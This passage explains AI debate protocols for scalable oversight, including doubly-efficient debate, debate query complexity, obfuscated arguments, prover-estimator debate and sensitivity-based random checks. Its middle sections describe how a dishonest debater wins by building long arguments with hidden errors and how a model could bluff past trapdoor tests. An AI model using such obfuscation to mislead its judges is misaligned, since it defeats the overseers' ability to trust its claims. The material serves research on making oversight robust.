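3. Combine the results statistically and look for reasons why the studies differ.

Most of this is mechanical, but whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement. The plan is therefore a program with access to a human oracle, and the task belongs to P^O. With 400 candidate studies and an hour of expert time for each, following the plan without AI would take 400 hours of judgement. A debate goes as follows:

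1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step. Wherever the plan calls for an expert's opinion, she writes the answer she predicts.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, because Alice either broke an instruction or mispredicted the expert.
3. The judge reads that step and the entries it depends on, and asks the expert if the step is a matter of opinion. If the step is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

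The expert now spends at most one hour, and the honest side always wins. If Alice's conclusion is false, her record must differ from a correct one somewhere. Her entries before the first difference are all right, so the entry there doesn't follow from them. Bob can find this entry by carrying out the plan himself. If Alice's record is correct, any step Bob challenges will pass the check.

Each honest debater goes through the plan once, which takes time proportional to T log T. The log T factor comes from tracking positions in the record. The judge's time is proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a question to the expert. Brown-Cohen and colleagues classify this as debate with cross-examination, because the judge can look up single entries in a record without reading the rest.

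The debaters' predictions have to be very accurate. Suppose Alice is honest but mispredicts the expert on 1% of the studies. Her record of 400 studies almost certainly contains a mistake, and Bob can win by pointing to it even if it doesn't affect the conclusion. If instead Alice lies about one study and Bob mispredicts 1%, he will suspect about four correct entries as well as the lie, so he may pick the lie only one time in five. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

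People answer the judge's questions only during training. Afterwards, the two models still debate each task, but no human takes part, and the user accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects. The user depends on Bob having learned to find errors, because nobody checks a step he doesn't mention. In the original proposal, by contrast, a trained model could answer without a debate.

### Halving the run

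A full record of the program's run is too long if the judge has to read everything the debaters send. For this case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the snapshot game from the proof that debate reaches PSPACE, in which the debaters keep halving the disputed part of the run. They work out the resources the game needs for a program that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory. The judge checks each snapshot's format and the single step left after the halving, asking a human one question if necessary.

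By their Theorem 5.1, for a program that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, honest debaters need time proportional to T log T, the judge needs time proportional to S log T, and the number of human queries is constant. For about a million steps (2²⁰) and 10,000 bits of memory, the debate takes 20 rounds, and the judge reads roughly 200,000 bits and asks at most one question. Debate saves the judge nothing if the program uses nearly as many bits of memory as it takes steps.

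Alice can run the program once and save her snapshots, so her work is proportional to T. Bob has to check a half in each round, but each half is half as long as the one before, so his total work is also proportional to T. With T = 2¹⁰⁰, the judge's part would still be manageable, but the honest debaters would again have an impossible amount of work.

Without an oracle, a single prover can also convince a fast verifier. In the best such protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, the verifier's time grows with S² rather than S, ignoring logarithmic factors. The protocol relies on proof techniques that fail when the program consults a human oracle.

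### When the AI has to find the plan

Now suppose the researcher only asks whether caffeine improves learning, and leaves the method to the AI. Alice first has to propose a plan and justify each part of it. The plan and its justification together form a witness. The program that checks this witness first confirms that every part of the justification is clearly correct, then carries out the plan. The debate is about Alice's record of running this longer program, and the debate still requires at most one question to a human.

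This task belongs to NP^O. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such problems arguably the most important for oversight, because they include any case where an AI proposes a plan and argues at length that it will work.

The theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has a good witness. Finding one could take exponential time, and the protocol doesn't help her do it. If a good plan exists but Alice can't find it, Bob wins, so a "no" verdict may only mean that she didn't find the plan. A "yes" verdict is more informative, because Alice needs a plan whose justification holds up to beat a competent Bob.

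### When people disagree

So far the expert has given one fixed answer to each question. But if three quarters of experts would call a study clearly flawed and a quarter wouldn't, neither answer is simply the right entry for Alice's record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by treating each query as a question to a randomly chosen person, much as developers already do when they train language models on human ratings. The debate then has extra steps for every entry in the record:

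1. Alice states the probability of "yes", say 0.75 for "this study is clearly flawed".
2. A copy of each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.5.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, Alice records "flawed"; otherwise she records "not flawed". Here she records "flawed".
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks her probability is wrong. The judge then asks a sample of people, and Alice loses if their answers are too far from 0.75.

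If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the record decides it. Alice and Bob draw the random numbers jointly because, if Alice drew them alone, she could state honest probabilities and still throw out every study whose results she disliked. When each debater picks a number, the combined result is uniformly random as long as one of them picks honestly.

Alice can still make errors too small for Bob to prove. An error of 0.1 percentage points in one entry hardly matters, but she could make one in every entry, always in the direction that helps her. The theorem therefore requires the program to be **K-Lipschitz**. Roughly, this means that if no answer's probability changes by more than ε, the probability that the program outputs "yes" changes by at most Kε, so small errors have little effect on the result when K is small.

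Suppose the experts are unanimous about each of 1,000 clauses, and then every answer gets a 0.1% chance of being reversed. The expected share of unreasonable clauses changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, but whether their number is odd or even changes with a probability of 43%. A debate can settle this parity question with one query if the lawyer is perfectly consistent, but when answers are random, the question is about as sensitive to small changes in their probabilities as a question can be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that little is lost, since asking for a statistic that a single person's answer can reverse is almost meaningless.

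That is convincing for parity, but "This contract contains no unreasonable clause" can be just as fragile. If the contract has 10,000 clauses and each has a 0.1% chance that the person asked will object, there will almost certainly be at least one objection. K is then about 10,000. The number of questions in the theorem grows with K², so the debate would take far more questions than asking about every clause. A better program would ask 100 people about each clause and count it as unreasonable only if most of them object. If the experts agree about every clause, this reduces K to about 3. The debaters do the extra work, since they can predict the additional answers, but clauses that split the experts evenly would still be a problem.

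These are the costs, up to constant factors:

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing to one step | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Random answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The last protocol saves human effort only if K is well below √T. Even then, "constant" need not mean small. For K = 1, the proof has the judge take about 20 million samples, because Alice's stated probability has to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. A sample of a hundred people would usually be enough to detect an error of ten points or more, so a program that tolerates coarser estimates might need far fewer. The theorem itself shows only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the task. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of this proof by computer, with somewhat different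 constants.)

The right side wins a single debate with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict brings this probability as close to 1 as desired, with the number of questions growing in proportion to the number of repetitions.

### Counting the bits that the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, the number of individual bits the judge looks up in the input and the debate transcript. For an exactly defined function f that takes n bits and returns 0 or 1, the **Debate Query Complexity**, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits with which the judge can always reach the right verdict, provided that the honest debater plays optimally. The transcript can be as long as the debaters like, and there is no human oracle.

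The main upper bound uses a circuit for f, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. Suppose the circuit has s gates and Alice claims that it outputs 0.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob gives the number of one gate. It should be a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or the output gate if Alice has written 1 there.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's value and its two inputs, which take three more. Bob wins if the value is wrong or if this is the output gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

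If the output really is 0, Alice can write the true values and Bob has nothing to point to. If it is 1, she must either admit this at the output gate or get some gate wrong, because correct gates would lead to the correct output. Therefore:

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3

A circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰) requires at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Each doubling of the circuit's size raises this bound by one bit.

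The circuit for (x or y) and (not y or z) has three gates if negating an input doesn't count as a gate. Suppose x, y and z are all 1, so the output is 1, but Alice claims it is 0. She might write the correct value 1 for the first bracket and a false 0 for the second. Bob points to the second bracket, and the judge sees that "not y or z" can't be 0 when z is 1. The judge reads two bits for the gate's number and three for the values of its inputs and output. Reading the whole input would have taken only three bits, so the method helps only with larger problems.

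In a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, the debaters can also walk from the output down to a single input bit. If Alice says that an "and" gate is 0, she must name one of its inputs that is 0. If that input comes from an "or" gate, Bob, who says it is 1, must name one of its inputs that is 1, and so on. The judge follows the path and checks the bit at the end, so the judge reads at most one more bit than the depth of the circuit. Walking is slightly better for shallow circuits, since a balanced tree with 1,024 inputs takes 11 bits, compared with 13 for pointing to a gate. For a circuit with 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates, walking takes 1,001 bits and pointing takes 23.

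An honest debater who points to gates needs only to evaluate the circuit, which takes time roughly proportional to its size. The definition of DQC allows debaters unlimited computing power, but problems with small circuits don't require it.

### Logarithmic reading and PSPACE

A function may have no small circuit and still have a low DQC. The main theorem of the 2026 paper is that the functions with a DQC of at most some fixed multiple of log n are exactly those in **PSPACE/poly**. In symbols,

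PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

where O(log n) means "at most a constant times log n, for large n" and has nothing to do with an oracle. PSPACE/poly contains the problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory and some free advice. The advice is a string of polynomial length that can depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. It comes in because DQC treats each input length separately, so the judge's rule for 1,000-bit inputs need not resemble the rule for 1,001-bit inputs.

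The proof that every problem in PSPACE/poly has such a debate starts from the debate that Irving and colleagues constructed for PSPACE. At the end of that debate, the judge does a polynomial-time calculation, which can be written as a circuit of polynomial size. In the new debate, Alice also writes down the value of every gate in this circuit, and Bob points to one of them. The judge checks only that gate instead of doing the whole calculation, which takes 33 bits if the circuit has a billion gates.

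For the other direction, suppose a judge reads at most a·log₂ n bits, for some constant a. Each bit can lead to two different choices of what to read next, so over all possible debates there are fewer than nᵃ places where the judge might look. A polynomial-size table can therefore list the judge's whole rule and serve as the advice. The debaters can skip any round that the judge would never look at. The remaining debate has polynomial length and a polynomial-time judge, so a program can work out who wins using polynomial memory.

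The same count of places gives a lower bound. A bit that the judge never looks at can't affect the verdict, so if f depends on all n input bits, the places where the judge might look must include every one of them. The judge must therefore read at least log₂ n bits.

For an input of a million bits, that minimum is 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that verification at this size takes "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity", but 20 is only the lower bound, and the upper bound depends on the problem. The upper bound is 43 bits for a circuit of n² gates and 63 for one of n³ gates, both still tiny compared with a million. For most functions, however, the judge has to read nearly n bits, because the possible rules for judges who read less are too few to cover them. Those functions have no short description, so this result may matter little for the tasks people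 give to AI systems.

Nobody knows how far the DQC of a typical problem lies above the minimum, and finding out would settle an old question about circuit size. Suppose someone proved that a problem in NP has a DQC of at least log₂ n + 6, which is 26 bits for a million-bit input. Since a problem solved by a circuit with s gates has a DQC of at most log₂ s + 3, any circuit for this problem would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound the paper cites for an explicitly defined problem is about 5n, from 2002. Theorists have tried for decades, with very little success, to prove that some problems in NP require large circuits. Either all efficiently computable functions have an extremely low DQC, or at least one of them needs larger circuits than anyone has proved.

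### Random checks

The coin-tossing judge of Condon and colleagues can read the whole input but reads only a constant number of bits of the debate. That constant is smaller than log n, but the two aren't directly comparable because the constant leaves out what the judge reads of the input.

If input bits count too, randomness can't save more than a constant number of bits in the main case. If two inputs differ only in bit i but have different correct answers, the honest debater for the first input can argue against the honest debater for the second. The resulting transcript could occur with either input, so the judge can tell the two apart only by reading bit i. A judge who reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits can look at less than an eighth of the possible positions, so is wrong too often. For a million-bit input, randomness could at best reduce the minimum from 20 bits to 17.

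Random checks also work less well once people supply some of the answers. In *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, Russell and Sundaram (1993) proved that, relative to a random oracle, a judge who reads at most nᵏ bits of the debate, with k fixed, can't settle every problem even in NP^O. In their counterexample, the question for the oracle is n²ᵏ bits long, so the judge can't read enough of the debate to know what to ask.

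### One question or twenty bits

Doubly-efficient debate takes a constant number of human judgements, while DQC grows with log n. These results are compatible because DQC counts every bit the judge reads, not only the human judgements. In the parity problem with a contract of 10,000 clauses and a consistent lawyer, the input x is the list of her answers, so reading one bit of x means asking her about one clause. A circuit of 9,999 gates, each computing whether its two inputs differ, can determine whether the number of unreasonable clauses is even. Bob needs 14 bits to name a gate. The judge reads those bits and the gate's two inputs and output, which makes 17 bits in all, and at most two of them are the lawyer's answers.

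With a million clauses, the judge would read up to 23 bits but still ask the lawyer at most two questions. The logarithm comes from having to find the disputed place. It also appears in doubly-efficient debate, as the log T in the judge's time. A computer can look up the place in the record, so this step needn't take any human time.

The questions can be long. If the dispute is about whether a 250-word passage justifies a step in Alice's plan, the person has to read the whole passage, which is about 12,000 bits of ordinary text, far more than the roughly 20 bits that locate it. The human effort a debate takes therefore depends mostly on the length and difficulty of its one question, and neither theorem guarantees that a person would find that question easy. The 2026 paper lists as open problems how human oracles affect the total amount of reading and whether debates between real language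 models show logarithmic scaling at all.

Both results also assume that Alice can write out the whole argument in steps that the judge or a human expert could check. This seems realistic in the caffeine example, because each decision to keep or drop a study comes with text from that study. But a model might recognise a flawed study from patterns it learned across millions of papers. Explaining that judgement in steps a person could check might take far more text than any AI could produce, and Bob would then have no complete record where he could point to a mistake.

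## Arguments whose error neither debater can find

An argument that breaks an AI's reasoning into steps people could check should exist, even when the AI can't write it out. Human judgement and the AI's work are both computations, and the extended Church–Turing thesis says that an ordinary computer can carry out any such computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that a polynomial slowdown can still be far too much. If putting the AI's reasoning into human terms squares the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion, which is more than any AI could write down.

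### Debates inside debates

To describe this situation, Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle. The human oracle still represents human judgement, while the AI oracle represents whatever the AI learned in training. Either can now answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". The AI oracle gives the same answer as the human oracle whenever the human oracle has one, and it also answers some questions that the human oracle can't. They assume that people can still reach those answers indirectly, through a program that breaks each question for the AI oracle into many questions for the human oracle.

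Suppose the AI reaches its conclusion in 1,000 steps, and it takes 1,000 human-judgeable steps to justify any one of them. A full record would have a million steps. In a **recursive debate**, Alice writes out only the parts that Bob disputes:

1. Alice writes down her own 1,000 steps.
2. Bob points to one that he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands that step into 1,000 human-judgeable ones.
4. Bob points to one of these, and the judge checks it with at most one question to a person.

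Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. The saving grows if her steps depend on other steps that people can't judge either. With four such levels, she writes 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

This works as long as Bob knows which step to dispute. But suppose the AI oracle answers "don't know" to every question in Alice's record, and she writes "no" each time, although one of the answers should be "yes". Bob may be certain that her conclusion is false without knowing which answer is wrong. If he guesses, he catches her in one debate out of 1,000. If he checks every step, he is back to a million. By contrast, when people can judge every step, Bob can carry out the plan himself and look for the first place where his record differs from Alice's.

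### Ten intervals and a hidden divisor

The standard example comes from prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 9,797 is prime. Bob can tell that this is false without finding a divisor. If N is a prime greater than 2, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by N, but for 9,797 the remainder is 7,291. (The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of this idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.) Alice defends her claim by listing the places where a divisor might be:

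- No number from 2 to 10 divides 9,797.
- No number from 11 to 20 divides it.
- The same holds for 21 to 30, and so on up to 91 to 98.

If a number isn't prime, it has a divisor no larger than its square root, which for 9,797 is just under 99. So the ten claims together would prove that 9,797 is prime. Nine of them are true, but the last is false, because 9,797 = 97 × 101.

With a four-digit number, Bob can find the false claim by trying the divisors one at a time. If N is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each, nobody knows a practical way to find it. Bob can still run the quick test and be sure that one of the ten claims is false. When he disputes one, Alice splits that interval into ten smaller ones and claims that each of those is empty too. If Bob could pick the right interval every time, he could factor N. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right at each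 of about 300 levels. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, but she doesn't need to, because she just claims that every interval is empty.

An **obfuscated argument** is one like this, which both debaters know is wrong although neither can find the error. The original PSPACE theorem doesn't have this problem, because its debaters have unlimited computing power and can factor any number.

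### Obfuscation in debates between people

People knew in theory that such arguments were possible some years before they ran into them in practice. In the physics debates that led to cross-examination, dishonest debaters had escaped by using ambiguous words. After the new rules prevented that, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could still win, often by building an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

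They also describe how a dishonest debater can build such an argument. She picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if her answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that, if it's false, assuming it helps to prove her answer. She then defends this claim with another chosen in the same way, and so on. After many repetitions, she has either arrived at a true claim or collected enough false premises to prove almost anything. She never needs to know which premises are false.

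The honest debater can only reply that each step is probably fine but that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. If an argument needs all 100 of its steps to be right, and each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the argument is sound with a probability of about 90%. If the chance is 1% per step, the probability is only about 37%. So the judge would have to tell a step that deserves 99.9% confidence from one that deserves 99%, which is more than one can expect of a human judge. In some honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, less than half of the argument tree contained about 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater.

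Barnes and Christiano looked for stylistic features that would let a judge recognise obfuscated arguments, without much success. Obfuscated arguments are long and fail if any one step fails, but the same is true of many honest ones. Obfuscated arguments also don't reflect the debater's real reasons for believing the conclusion. But an honest expert may rely on instincts that she can't pass on to a layperson, in which case she too has to construct an argument she never used herself.

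The example about prime numbers is easier than most in this respect. Barnes and Christiano don't think it would defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. A skilled opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that the proof is correct, whereas failure to find a divisor of a 600-digit number is very weak evidence that the number is prime. There was no similar contrast between strong and weak evidence in the physics arguments.

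Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters with limited computing power could still use clever shortcuts to guide a judge through enormous arguments. They came to the fairly pessimistic view that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. In complexity terms, debaters who run in polynomial time can establish only claims in MA, a version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins. MA is far below PSPACE, and also far below NEXP, the class that cross-examination reaches when debaters have unlimited computing power.

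### Testing Alice on problems with a known answer

Alice is bluffing when she claims to know that each of the ten intervals is empty. Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob test that claim. Bob multiplies two primes of his own, such as 89 × 103 = 9,167, and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate which intervals contain a divisor of the result. This is a **trapdoor instance**, a question that only Bob can easily answer because he built it around a secret solution. If the copy says that the interval from 81 to 90 is empty, Bob moves the debate to that claim and wins by producing 89. If the copy answers correctly, he has to go back and dispute a step of the original argument.

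This works only if Bob can construct such questions and Alice can't tell them apart from the ones that come up in real debates. Otherwise she can bluff on the real questions and admit that she can't answer the planted ones. A commenter on the proposal asked why she wouldn't do that anyway, since a fresh copy of Alice would notice that it doesn't know Bob's secret factors. The reply was that her admissions should then count as evidence that she can't answer the original questions either, but that this requires a way to show that the two sets of questions are equally hard, which nobody knew how to formalise usefully.

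Some problems don't allow planted solutions at all. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into a string of bits that looks random, and nobody knows how to work backwards from the output. Consider two problems about such a function:

- Given x, find a w such that hashing x and w together gives all zeros.
- Given x and a target y, find a w such that hashing x and w together gives y.

In the second problem, Bob can pick x and w at random, hash them, and announce the result as his target y. The question looks like any other, but he knows the answer. In the first problem he can't choose the target, so he would have to find a pair that hashes to all zeros, which is as infeasible for him as for Alice. So if Alice builds an argument out of claims like "there is no such w in this range", Bob can't test her.

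Brown-Cohen and Irving also tried a general condition that would guarantee planted solutions. If every type of question came up as often as its opposite, Bob could pick a possible solution at random and then ask whichever of the two questions it answers. But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. A program can quickly check whether a map has a route of at most a given length between two towns. Deciding whether there is a route longer than that which visits no place twice is as hard as any problem in NP. The condition would therefore require an honest Alice to solve problems that may have no efficient algorithm.

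### Bob sets odds and Alice bets

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* left this problem open, but a year later Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a different approach in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob now has to say how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, instead of where her mistake is, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

In **prover-estimator debate**, Alice is the prover, who may argue for either answer, and Bob is the estimator. The debate has d levels. At each level, an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, combines the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim above them.

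1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the subclaims. He can also say how they depend on each other, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. A trusted random process draws answers to the subclaims according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule combines them. Alice wins or loses points depending on how the result compares with Bob's probability for the claim.
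5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they return to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim. At the bottom level, a person's judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let Alice's bet be +1 if she says that Bob's probability is too low, −1 if she says it's too high, and 0 if she accepts it. The payoffs are as follows, where r is a fixed number below 1:

| Stage | Alice's payoff |
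|---|---|
| Start | rᵈ⁺¹ if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer, otherwise 0 |
| Level k, from d down to 1 | rᵏ × her bet × (combined result − Bob's probability) |
| Bottom | her bet × (human answer − Bob's probability) |

Bob's score is the negative of Alice's total. The stakes rise as the debate goes deeper, so that a debater who has lost points to an early lie can win them all back when the lie is exposed.

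### Three small debates

Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, the agreed rule is to answer "yes" if most of nine trials support it, and six of them do. There is one level of subclaims, and r is 1/3.

If both debaters are honest, Bob gives "yes" a probability of 100%. Alice answers "yes", receives (1/3)² ≈ 0.11 points, and has nothing to bet on afterwards.

Now suppose Bob says 40% instead. This cuts Alice's expected payoff at the start to 0.04, which saves Bob about 0.07, but he then loses 0.2 whether he estimates the nine trials honestly or tries to stay consistent with 40%. If he estimates them honestly, the combined result is "yes", and Alice, who bet that 40% was too low, wins ⅓ × (1 − 0.4) = 0.2. To stay consistent, he has to make the majority come out as "no" 60% of the time, and each time he must deny at least two of the six supporting trials. By spreading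 his denials evenly, he can keep the probability of each supporting trial at 80%. Alice then bets that 80% is too low for one of them, a person confirms that the trial supports the claim, and she wins 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

Next, suppose Alice falsely claims that 9,797 is prime and lists her ten intervals. Suppose also that a person can check one interval but neither debater can tell which one contains the divisor. Bob has run the quick test, so he gives "prime" a probability of 0%, and Alice gets nothing at the start. He then says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each claim a 90% probability of being true. Every random draw therefore contains one false claim, and the combined result is always "not prime", as he predicted. If Alice picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9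 once, so on average she gains nothing. Betting that it's too high is no better. Bob therefore beats the obfuscated argument without finding the divisor, and Alice would have done better to admit that the number isn't prime, which would have given her 0.11.

In the last case, the number is 9,973, which is prime, and an honest Alice gives the same argument about ten intervals. A dishonest Bob can make the same estimates as before. Alice again gets nothing at the start, then wins 0.1 by betting that 90% is too low. This is less than the 0.11 that an honest Bob would have lost, so Bob does better by lying. With 100 intervals, Alice would get only 0.01. The developers could fix this by lowering r to 1/10, so that an honest Bob loses only 0.01 at the start, but with several levels the rewards for honesty soon become too small to train on.

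### Stability

Whether Bob can profit from lying depends on how sensitive Alice's argument is to small errors. Let pᵢ be the true probability of subclaim i and pᵢ′ Bob's estimate, and let P and P′ be the resulting probabilities of the main claim. In the original definition, an argument is **(ε, ρ)-stable** if

|pᵢ′ − pᵢ| < ε for every i implies |P′ − P| < ρε

The original theorem required ρ = ½, so errors had to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. Its condition also used the probability of each subclaim given the answers drawn for the earlier ones. In July 2026 the researchers corrected an error in the theorem and replaced the condition with a simpler one, **ρ-stability**, which uses each subclaim's overall probability and allows ρ to be greater than 1. Under ρ-stability, if Bob is off by at most ε on every subclaim, he is off by at most ρε on the main claim.

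In the caffeine example, Bob had to be off by 0.2 on the individual trials to be off by 0.6 on the main claim, so ρ is 3. The argument with ten intervals has a ρ of 10, because ten errors of 0.1 are enough to turn certainty that a number is prime into certainty that it isn't. In general, if a conclusion requires all m steps to be right, ρ is m.

Researchers who combine the results of many medical trials often do a similar check, leaving out each trial in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. Programmers can make their claims more stable too. To show that her code is correct, Alice can provide many overlapping tests instead of one subtle argument, so that Bob's doubts about any particular test don't matter much.

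### What the theorem guarantees

In the revised version, r is 1/ρ, and the proof establishes two things:

- **Completeness**: if an honest Alice has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however powerful Bob is.
- **Soundness**: whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average payoff below c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly. The error η can be as small as desired if Bob does enough work.

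In the caffeine example, an honest Alice who always has a good argument earns at least 0.11 per debate, while an Alice who is wrong on 20% of the questions can earn little more than 0.09 against a good Bob, so she does better by being right. More precisely, if suitable arguments exist for all but a small fraction ε of the questions, then in equilibrium Alice answers all but a fraction of about 5ε correctly. Developers could also tell from her average payoff whether training had succeeded.

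Soundness doesn't require stable arguments. If Alice offers a fragile or obfuscated argument for a false claim, Bob can still keep her payoff low. But when stable arguments are missing, an honest Alice can't prove some true claims, which makes the method less useful.

Bob has an advantage because he only has to be as well informed as Alice. A weather forecaster who says "90% chance of rain" on days when it rains nine times out of ten will sometimes be wrong, but nobody can profit from betting against her without knowing something about the weather that she doesn't. Similarly, Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't find a winning pattern in his mistakes. The proof constructs these probabilities step by step, starting from arbitrary ones. Each step checks whether Alice has a bet that would make money on average and, if she does, shifts Bob's probabilities to remove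 most of her profit. Each correction brings the probabilities closer to the truth by at least some minimum amount, so a limited number of corrections is enough.

### The price of being the estimator

This takes Bob a lot of computing power, because he needs to represent all 2ᵐ combinations of answers to m subclaims. The bound on his work contains a factor of at least 2²ᵐ, which is over a million for ten subclaims and infeasibly large for 99. The theorem is therefore useful only if Alice splits each claim into a few subclaims. Bob's work also grows with 1/η², and η has to be smaller than the payoffs it is meant to protect. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, those payoffs are about 1/4,000.

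It's also unclear how anyone would find this Bob. Each correction in the proof compares his probabilities with the true answers, and getting those can take exponential time. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of moderate size exists, but ordinary training might not produce him. AISI's research agenda on complexity theory describes the exponential-time procedure as probably unavoidable in general. Its open questions include which natural assumptions would let a faster procedure work, whether a protocol could work with a weaker Bob, and whether Alice has to estimate probabilities as accurately as the proof assumes when she chooses where to continue.

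The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still get individual ones wrong. Bob's strategy is also tailored to Alice's, so if she changes hers, his estimates may develop a new pattern that she can exploit. In game theory this is a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. For experiments with language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has time to adapt.

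Barnes called the formalisation a big accomplishment when Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. But she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. That seems fair, since many of the honest arguments in her physics debates depended on every step, and the theorem offers least for such arguments.

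### Independent evidence

Replacing each step of a fragile argument with a vote can make the argument stable. If an expert is right about a step 90% of the time, the majority of five such experts is right 99% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* adapts this idea by replacing the five experts with several pieces of evidence about each step, each of which must point to the right answer with high probability whatever the others show.

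If the five experts all rely on the same faulty dataset, they'll all be wrong, and their vote is no better than a single opinion. Asking them more questions won't reveal this, so somebody has to know it from another source. AISI's agenda warns that an AI could make a claim look well supported by supplying many pieces of evidence from one source. Human biases cause the same problem, because different people tend to make the same mistakes. Independence therefore matters more than stability, since an unstable argument at worst keeps Alice from proving something true, while making it stable with votes that aren't independent may let her prove something false.

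Some steps aren't suited to voting at all. Before collecting evidence on caffeine, for example, Alice has to decide what "helps students learn" means, and if she gets that wrong, no number of trials will correct her conclusion. The theorem assumes that everyone, including Bob, already knows the right answer to such steps. AISI's agenda calls this assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

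### Random checks instead of estimates

A protocol from October 2026 removes several of these drawbacks. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) noticed that ρ-stability is the same as **fractional block sensitivity**, which complexity theorists already used to study how many places a verifier has to check in an untrusted proof.

In the caffeine example, Alice claims that six of nine trials support her. Overturning the majority requires reversing at least two of these six answers, and there are 15 pairs to choose from. Each pair gets a weight, and the weights of all pairs containing the same trial can add up to at most 1. Each trial belongs to five pairs, so each pair can have a weight of 1/5, which gives a total of 15/5 = 3. The largest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ found earlier.

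The same calculation, turned round, gives Bob a strategy. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least two of the six trials don't support it, so a trial picked at random exposes her with a probability of at least 2/6, which is 1/ρ. Li and colleagues prove that this works for any rule. For every way of combining the subclaims, there are probabilities with which Bob can pick one so that he hits a false claim at least once in ρ attempts. Their protocol is accordingly much simpler:

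1. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob either shows that ρ is above an agreed limit, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim.
3. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. After d levels, a person judges the one that is left.

A single debate with d levels exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. If there are three levels with 99 papers at each, and Alice claims that two thirds of them support her, ρ is about 4. Bob then exposes a false claim in at least one of every 64 debates on average. About 290 debates are enough to catch a lie with 99% probability, whereas the full tree has 970,299 subclaims at the bottom.

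Bob needs no estimates here and no knowledge of Alice's strategy. He picks at random, using probabilities he calculates from the agreed rule and Alice's answers. If he knows where the mistake is, he can go straight to it. Being honest is therefore the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this holds for every individual question rather than on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, but their paper, like the one on prover-estimator debate, is theoretical and doesn't test this with language models.

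The protocol still doesn't find the flaw in a fragile argument. If Alice claims that exactly 50 of 99 papers support her, a single mistake would reverse the majority, and ρ is 50. Bob wins by pointing this out, even if all 50 papers do support her. If the limit on ρ is below 10, he also wins against the ten intervals, both for 9,797 and for 9,973. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because an argument that depends on every detail is suspect when each detail is a matter of fuzzy human judgement. That is a good reason to distrust a majority of one among 99 papers, but it's less convincing for a legal or engineering argument with 30 necessary steps, each of which an expert could judge reliably.

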